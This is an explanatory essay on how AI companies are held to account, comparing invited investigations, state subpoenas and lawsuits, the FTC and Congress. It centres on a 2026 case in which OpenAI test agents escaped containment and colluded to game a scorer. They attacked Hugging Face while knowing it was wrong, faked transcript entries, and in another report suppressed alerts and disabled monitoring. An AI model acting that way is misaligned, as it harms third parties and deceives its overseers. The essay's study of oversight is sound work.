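# How AI companies are held to account: outside investigators and regulators compared with company rules and industry pledges

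## What it takes to hold an AI company to account

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. The frontier moves as models improve, and definitions of it differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best, while each law on the subject sets its own threshold.

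Regulators, state attorneys general, legislative committees and courts put pressure on AI companies to behave well from outside, while pressure from inside comes from a company's board, staff and written rules. The most important rules are usually in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for (such as helping someone make a biological weapon) and what it will do if it finds them. Companies also make joint pledges, which carry no legal penalty of their own. Some of these arrangements fall well short of accountability, though supporters describe them all as forms of it.

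### What counts as accountability

The usual definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to tell whether the European Union's agencies and officials were accountable to anybody. He complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. A forum is a person or body with standing to ask, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor need not be a government, so the definition also applies to companies.

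Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he counts a ruined reputation as well as a fine, and the forum need not impose the sanction itself. Ombudsmen in many countries can't enforce anything, for example, but parliament can read their findings and press the minister to act. He also accepts that an actor may take on the obligation voluntarily, as when an agency submits to an audit that no law requires. So a safety committee that a company sets up for itself can hold the company to account, provided the committee can question management and its findings can lead to consequences.

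People most often mistake transparency for accountability. A developer that publishes two hundred pages of test results gives outsiders evidence to examine, but no particular body has to examine it, and the company need not reply to anyone who does. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI laboratories to go further and record the name of the person behind every consequential decision, but they consider even that insufficient on its own: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration."

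Responsibility differs from accountability in that it concerns what a person owes to others, whether or not anybody is checking. In the 1940s the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer disagreed over how to restrain civil servants. Friedrich trusted an inner check, while Finer wanted extensive control from outside. *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate* reduces the dispute to a contrast between accountability, which means obeying orders, and responsibility, which means acting on one's own judgement of the greater good. Much of the argument over AI companies is also about whether to rely on an inner check or outside control.

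Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. The consequences can be very large, but a company that settles a lawsuit may pay without explaining anything, and a safety lapse that hurts nobody may create no liability.

### Four questions and a skipped test

Whether an arrangement holds a company to account depends on who sets the standard, who can obtain the facts, who judges, and what happens after a breach. These questions closely follow a list by the political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*: establishing facts, formulating and applying standards, and building the capability to sanction.

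Tarn, an invented AI developer, promises in its safety framework to test before each release whether the new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The test takes three weeks. A competitor announces a launch, and Tarn's chief executive releases the model without running the test. The table compares what happens if Tarn's policy is the only rule that applies with what happens if a regulator has subpoena power. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. If the recipient refuses, the issuer can ask a court to enforce it.

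| | Company policy alone | Regulator with subpoena power |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Tarn, which can amend the policy the next morning | A legislature or agency, or Tarn itself if the law binds it to its published policy |
| Who can obtain the facts? | Tarn's managers, and the board as far as managers tell it | The regulator, which can demand test logs and messages and take testimony from staff |
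| Who judges? | The chief executive, or a committee of the board | The regulator, then a court if Tarn appeals |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever Tarn's leaders choose, plus bad press if somebody leaks | Depending on the law, a fine, an order to run the test, or a halt to sales |

If only the company's policy applies, Tarn's customers see a release that looks like any other, and nobody outside learns that there is anything to ask about unless an employee talks. The regulator is better placed, but investigators send subpoenas when they already suspect something. To catch an undisclosed omission, they also need routine reports or inspections.

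Compulsion is not much use without a standard, either. If no law requires the virus test and Tarn never claimed to have run it, investigators may end up with a complete record of something lawful. A false claim would change that. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission already acts against unsubstantiated claims about AI products under ordinary consumer-protection law. (BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes and has an interest in the debate, though not obviously on this point.)

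The company policy allows a faster response. Tarn's board could order the test the same afternoon. The regulator might need months, with Tarn's lawyers contesting the scope of every demand, and by then Tarn may have replaced the model.

### Between inside and outside

Accountability is external when the company does not appoint and cannot dismiss the body that judges it. A court passes this test, but a board's safety committee does not, however strict its members are. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the test more bluntly, asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Many real arrangements meet some of these conditions but not others, so it makes more sense to treat external accountability as a matter of degree.

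Internal audit is near the inner end. It is a team of employees or contractors who check whether the company follows its own rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends such teams to strengthen the board's oversight. That oversight could be stronger. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver got above 25%.

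A company-funded oversight board is further removed from the company. The best-known example is the Oversight Board that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its decisions on what users may post. A founding member describes it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). Meta chose many of the first members, though the board now does its own recruiting, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company. When the board overturned the removal of an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities, Meta reversed its decision. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, so Meta can keep a policy even if the board overturns every decision it reviews under that policy.

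When a company invites outsiders to investigate it, they may be entirely independent in outlook, but the company has agreed what they will see and what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues note that such access typically rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work. A paid auditor is in a stronger position if it applies a standard that the company did not write, but it also wants to keep the company as a client. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions to audit its books, and both firms collapsed.

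Regulators are the furthest removed from the companies, but even they are not entirely independent of them. Sawaf (2026) observes in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that current rules reach AI systems through the reporting and cooperation of the companies that build them. This describes a regulator that reads what companies send it more accurately than one with the legal power to inspect.

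An arrangement can also be more internal on some questions than on others. When a law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, the company still sets the standard, but someone outside the company judges whether it has met it.

### The case for each side

The first argument for internal rules is that the people who trained a model know where its records are and which results looked odd. They can see trade secrets and security-sensitive details that the company has good reason to keep from outsiders, and they can act within hours. Outside pressure may even make them worse at their jobs. In *Accountability in the Public Sector*, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and concluded that pursuing political and bureaucratic accountability had distracted NASA from its strength, professional standards. They thought the reforms after the accident were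 as likely to deepen the agency's problems as to improve its performance. The lesson applies only partly to AI companies, because their engineers also have to contend with a launch schedule and, unlike NASA's, a share price.

The main objection to internal rules is that people can end up judging their own decisions. At Tarn, the person who wanted to skip the test would also judge whether skipping it was acceptable. Brundage and colleagues describe a milder, everyday form, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a release can go out on time. Sawaf thinks the problem is one of logic as well as incentives, because a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all. This seems too strong, since companies do catch and correct their own mistakes, and Bovens's definition of accountability allows for a committee that can really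 discipline a chief executive. But a company can always change its rules. According to Just Security, Anthropic did so in February 2026 when it dropped the central pledge of its safety policy.

Industry self-regulation seems to work best when it is backed by outside pressure and checks. After a deadly chemical accident in 1984, American chemical manufacturers created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox examined it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that opportunism can overcome even a powerful scheme, and that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes face a threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups, are evaluated clearly and impartially, and often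 have third parties check compliance.

Outside bodies are independent and have the power to compel companies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six ways of governing AI and rated the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices "strong". Manufacturers must supply evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees debate that evidence, and the agency can withdraw the device from the market. Rost rated software that predicts reoffending for American sentencing courts only "strained", partly because trade-secret claims block access to information. Rost calls voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest institutional design of the six, but also the one that operates for the most capable systems. These are one analyst's ratings, and the FDA mostly reviews narrow systems that its staff can still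 assess, so its record may be a poor guide to how a regulator would cope with a frontier model.

Outside bodies look weakest on expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with new kinds of model, but they credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

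A regulator that lacks expertise is also more prone to capture, which means it comes to serve the industry it regulates. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the risk is greater when innovation is fast, the industry knows far more than the regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture doesn't require bribery. Lawyers, hospitals and media companies might also put pressure on a central AI regulator to protect their own business. Deference to industry can be deadly, as when the American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX and two crashes killed 346 people.

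Politicians can misuse a regulator's powers too. When the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, some commentators saw the move as retaliation for the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models.

### Self-regulation under threat

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought that state regulation and self-regulation could be combined. They proposed that regulators let companies police themselves for as long as that works, while showing that they are ready to get tougher. Their best-known illustration is a pyramid of responses. At the wide base, the regulator uses persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence or shuts the plant, and, at the tip, revokes the licence. A company that starts cooperating gets gentler treatment again.

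The steps in the middle matter because a regulator that has only a drastic penalty can hardly ever use it. Taking a television station off the air over a minor offence, for example, is politically impossible, and the station's owners know it. A company facing a flat penalty can also gain by stalling, since delay postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. If the penalty rises with each refusal, the company no longer gains by stalling.

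Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and automatic punishment at the top. They placed "enforced self-regulation", an idea Braithwaite had published in 1982, just above the base. Under this approach, each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. Laws that require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks are very similar.

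The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers and almost never used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. But Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show how well these agencies met their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may be formidable enough not to need them, or it may be captured by the industry it regulates. They wanted citizen groups involved in regulation partly to guard against capture. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that one reason officials like the pyramid is that it lends theoretical support to the professional autonomy they want anyway.

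The threat also has to be believable. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They want AI laboratories to face the escalating steps that bank supervisors use, from a question to a warning to an order. They complain that the evaluators some laboratories have promised to let in would have access but no power to stop anything.

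At Tarn, a regulator following the pyramid would begin with a letter asking for the missing test results, and the chief executive, knowing that tougher steps would follow, might well run the test. But the pyramid assumes that early offences are survivable and that the regulator has time to escalate. That is usually true of a nursing home with poor records, one of the book's examples. If Tarn's untested model can help an amateur make a virus, the letter comes too late. The regulator would have needed the power to hold back the release, which in Bovens's terms is control, not accountability.

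## The Hugging Face break-in: an invited investigation and a state subpoena

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) tries to break into a target program through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

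OpenAI did not stop the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's public announcement to July 21. The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

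Two inquiries followed. OpenAI invited three outside researchers onto its premises and agreed with them on what they would examine. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded documents, said he received hardly any, and sued.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

AI has no standing accident board like those that investigate plane crashes, so OpenAI could choose its investigators. It chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' claims about their risks. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked under contract. They published their terms and findings on August 26, 2026, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

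The two sides reached agreement on July 29, and the researchers started that evening, expecting to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, in early August to clarify how it had compiled the data and in mid-August to fill gaps they had pointed out. The visits took six days in total.

They had seven questions to answer:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
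- How did they reason?
- Did they try to hide what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The day before the agreement, METR had published its own list of ideas for investigating such incidents. The first six questions closely resemble items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. All seven concern the agents or the test, not what anyone at OpenAI knew or decided.

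OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. In a talk at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI had described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and an intrusion into its own systems that continued after July 13. METR agreed not to examine either, and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. METR also didn't address whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

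Within those limits, the researchers had generous access. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which companies usually keep private), as well as the contents of the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not query the main model involved, an experimental one that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

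METR took no fee. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000.

An outsider who depends on a company for data has to worry about what the company left out, and METR had a fairly good way of checking. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set could mislead because it contained only agents whose behaviour already looked suspicious. On the third visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts (some of them duplicates) from a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. One weakness of this check is that the record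 of the board also came from OpenAI.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. To keep cuts like these from misleading readers, who can't see what was removed, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text mentions it.

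### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents had found a way to talk to one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. So the agents worked together to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group.

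Hugging Face had concluded from its own investigation that the intruders were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could hardly have known this, since the evidence was in the chains of thought. (The check that worried the agents most did not exist. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had broken in, but OpenAI had never set that up.)

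The investigators also found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes they caught were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

METR also acknowledged that AI assistants did most of the reading, because three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days when a single one might run to millions of words. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught the assistants making mistakes, and one described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not notice any lies but was not confident that it would have. Its findings about large numbers of agents are probably more reliable than its account of any one agent's intent.

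### Whether this was independent

OpenAI later described the result as a "separate independent report" that it had "commissioned and published" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Critics object that the two descriptions conflict. OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the limits of the inquiry, supplied all the evidence and the tools for reading it, and controlled the redactions. It could also have declined to offer a second visit if it had disliked how the first one went.

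METR concedes part of this in a footnote. It writes that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which sentences it softened as a result. An investigator with a statutory right of entry would have less reason to make such calls, because it would not need to be invited back.

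Still, without METR's investigation, the only report in August would have been OpenAI's own. OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's and drew partly on METR's work, but METR had not seen it in advance and did not vouch for it. A company reporting alone probably would not have volunteered that its agents knew they were doing wrong, or that one of its commercial models took part in the attack alongside the experimental one. METR also got the larger set of transcripts by pointing out in a draft that the first set was incomplete. An internal team might have noticed the gap too, but would have had less reason to mention it in public.

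Both sides have a point, but they are addressing different questions. The report's account of how the agents behaved is detailed and candid about its weaknesses, and there is little sign that OpenAI distorted the findings. METR did not assess whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly, because it had agreed not to. In Bovens's terms, METR could question OpenAI's staff but could not pass judgement on the company, and its findings led to no consequences.

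### Three dismissals

An invited investigation also depends on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that the dismissals had damaged a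 culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

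Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules to protect them, and people who work on safety can break those rules like anyone else. Only Korbak's account links a dismissal to METR, and he did not claim that the trouble concerned the Hugging Face inquiry specifically. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on the answer. The next time METR visits, an OpenAI researcher who wonders whether a detail is safe to mention has a reason to leave it out. METR can't protect that researcher and would probably never learn what it had missed.

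### California demands documents

On August 4, while METR's investigation was still under way, several state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that many of them enforce (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). At that point they had only public information, including press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

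Unlike a letter from attorneys general or members of Congress, a subpoena does not leave the recipient free to answer as it pleases. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation (the organisation's nonprofit side) and OpenAI Group PBC (the business) in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit.

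The complaint focuses on OpenAI, unlike METR's report, which covered the agents and not the company. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions. He says the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

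One of Bonta's charges is that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with its models. METR offers some support for this, although it had agreed not to assess safeguards. It says the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol were intentionally off during the tests, and thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Testers have an innocent reason to turn the filters off, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But doing so makes containment of the test more important, and Bonta disputes that the containment was adequate.

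Three further allegations bear on whether OpenAI can be trusted to police itself.

According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, also citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them. But the larger figure may include cases where an agent accessed something it shouldn't have and did nothing there, and a company might reasonably not publish each of those. A full list would show whether the two figures are comparable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to supply detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

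He also claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on company rules, because OpenAI wrote those policies and could have made them easier to follow.

Finally, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. METR, which had no power to compel disclosure, had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks of its first visit.

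OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also disputed the charge of stonewalling, saying that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, but he didn't address the gap between 80 and 27. If every major lab does have the problem, that is as much a reason to sue more of them as it is a reason not to sue OpenAI.

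All of this comes from the state's pleading, where it makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it has yet to prove. Defendants in California ordinarily have 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come before mid-December.

### Two legal theories

California has no general law against testing AI models carelessly. Bonta therefore relies on two older and much broader ones.

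The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough for liability. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the state can sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of other laws. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, for instance if it does consumers more harm than good. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning here than in criminal law. The state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer lost money.

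Public nuisance, an even older theory, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Textbook examples include blocking a public road or filling a neighbourhood with fumes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it. This theory has the advantage of not depending on what OpenAI promised. But the known harm is small and most of the danger lies in the future, so a court would have to accept that the risk of another escape is itself an interference with public rights. OpenAI will presumably answer that it has since rebuilt its test environments.

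The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already sued OpenAI in June on the same two legal theories, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, over harms that it attributes to ChatGPT, including addiction among minors. Unlike California, Florida also sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

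The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each person whom a misleading statement reached, and that came to a million Californians, they would owe $5 billion. For OpenAI, the orders may matter more than the money. A judge could end up deciding how a frontier developer must isolate and monitor its experiments. Judges have no particular expertise in that, so they would have to rely on expert witnesses or appoint a monitor.

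### How a broken promise becomes illegal

The deception claim matters well beyond this case, because it offers a way to enforce promises that carry no penalty of their own.

Tarn, the invented developer, skipped its virus test. If its website says it tests every model for biological risks before release, an attorney general can sue over that false statement even if no law requires the test. Tarn still wrote the standard, but the state can demand its records, and a court decides the case and may impose a penalty or issue an order.

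Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to hold them. An internal policy that OpenAI never published can't have misled anyone, but evidence that the company ignored it would help to show that the public assurances were wrong and that people at OpenAI had reason to know.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It asks whether a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A first offence usually brings only an order, and a fine follows if the company breaks it. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the two settled on an order that took effect in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating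 that order. The penalties escalated as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but slowly, with seven years between the steps.

Using deception law to police AI safety has some obvious weaknesses. The promise has to be definite. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, whereas "we test every model before release" can be checked. The promise also has to matter to the people who heard it. OpenAI could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot for the quality of the company's internal test environments, and it isn't clear how a court would respond. (The state might say that business customers do care whether their supplier's experiments attack other companies.)

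A bigger worry is that a company would be harder to sue for deception if it had promised nothing about its test environments, though its tests would be no safer. If courts treat safety promises as binding, cautious lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them and word them vaguely.

Voluntary disclosure has the same problem. Some of Bonta's material comes from OpenAI itself. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's October report that agents deployed inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor that looked less hard for problems, or published less, would have given him less to quote. This is close to METR's fear that companies will be discouraged from inviting outside investigators. It's a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for everyone, but it does little to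 justify leniency toward a company that discloses 27 of 80 incidents.

### The federal investigation

The FTC is also investigating. It opened its inquiry earlier in 2026, and on September 30 *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was about to demand information. Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency had sent the demands to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the same.

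Most of what the public knows about the contents of the FTC's demands comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. It adds that the FTC plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. The request for marketing materials is what one would expect in a deception case, where investigators compare what a company told its customers with its own records. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". OpenAI responded to Bonta in similar terms.

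The FTC has not explained why this probe names METR, which sells nothing to consumers. The agency may be interested in METR as a witness. METR wrote a private report for OpenAI with three times as many passages of raw reasoning as the public version. If METR still has a copy, the FTC could demand it, and OpenAI's right to redact binds METR but not a federal agency. That would make invited investigations more useful to regulators, but it might also make companies more reluctant to invite investigators.

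### A breach that nobody reported for months

Outsiders can investigate an incident, whether by invitation or subpoena, only if they know about it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack and raised the alarm. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

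During those three months OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, gave a conference talk about it, hosted METR three times and published a long report. METR's work could not have alerted the Australians, because METR had agreed not to look for a wider pattern. Bonta's subpoena came too late to alert them. His complaint lists attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't name a country.

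The delay might mean that OpenAI withheld the news, or that it took months to find the breach in its own records. A legal deadline for reporting, such as the one in California's SB 53, addresses withholding, but it does little about slow detection unless companies must also monitor their agents well enough to find breaches. A duty to report to California officials is also of limited use to a health department in Canberra.

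### What each route could reach

The table sets the three inquiries side by side, counting the days from OpenAI's announcement on July 21.

| | METR and Redwood Research | California | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, the message board, talks with nine researchers | The figure of more than 80 losses of control, but few documents, according to the state | Not public |
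| Off limits | OpenAI's decisions and safeguards, the main model, events outside the agreed dates | Nothing in principle, though OpenAI can contest each demand | Nothing in principle, though companies can contest each demand |
| Can publish | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions | What it files in court, unless a judge seals it | Its case or settlement, if there is one |
| Can compel | Nothing | Documents and testimony, and changes in conduct and payment if it wins | Documents and testimony, and changes in conduct if it wins or settles |
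| Speed | Report after 36 days | Subpoena after 71 days, lawsuit after 118 | Demands after 85 days |

Although California had far more formal power than METR, it had obtained far less evidence by November. Companies under investigation commonly hand over as little as they think they can justify. OpenAI also had good reason to treat the two differently. It knew what METR would ask and could remove secrets before publication, while anything it gave Bonta might be used in a lawsuit against it.

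The state could still end up seeing more than METR did. Now that Bonta has sued, his lawyers can ask for documents under the court's rules, question OpenAI's employees under oath and ask a judge to penalise a refusal. They could request the transcripts that METR read, as well as those from May, June and late July that it never saw. They could also ask who knew about the earlier escapes and why the tests went on. The case may take years, and if OpenAI settles first, the public might learn very little. Bonta's office would probably also have to hire experts to make sense of the transcripts, which METR's three specialists only just managed to do with AI assistance and $400,000 worth of computing.

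## Congress: what its committees can and cannot force companies to disclose

California's attorney general and the FTC investigate companies that they think may have broken a law. A committee of the US Congress can investigate any subject on which Congress might legislate, so it can also ask about conduct that was careless but legal. But a committee can't punish what it finds, and members of the minority party can't force a company to answer them. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had made most of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in letters that the companies were free to ignore.

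### From a letter to a contempt vote

Suppose a former employee tells a Senate committee that Tarn, the invented developer, skipped its virus test. An investigation would usually go like this:

1. The committee checks that it has jurisdiction. Each chamber's rules divide subjects among its committees, and several could claim this one, since it touches on public health, national security and consumer protection.
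2. The chair writes to Tarn's chief executive with questions, a list of documents and a deadline a few weeks away.
3. Tarn's lawyers negotiate. Most companies send something at this stage, because they would rather choose what to hand over.
4. If the committee wants more, it issues a subpoena. Most House committees let the chair do this alone. Many Senate committees require the agreement of the senior member from the other party, or a vote.
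5. Staff question Tarn's employees in private, either in a voluntary interview or in a deposition under oath. The committee may then call executives to a public hearing.
6. If Tarn refuses to comply with the subpoena, the committee can recommend that the full chamber hold it in contempt.

To enforce a contempt vote, the chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, since contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by one to twelve months in jail. By law, the local US attorney must put the case before a grand jury, but in practice the department decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, who served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee on the January 6 attack. It declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also held in contempt. Prosecution also punishes the refusal without forcing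 anyone to hand over the documents.

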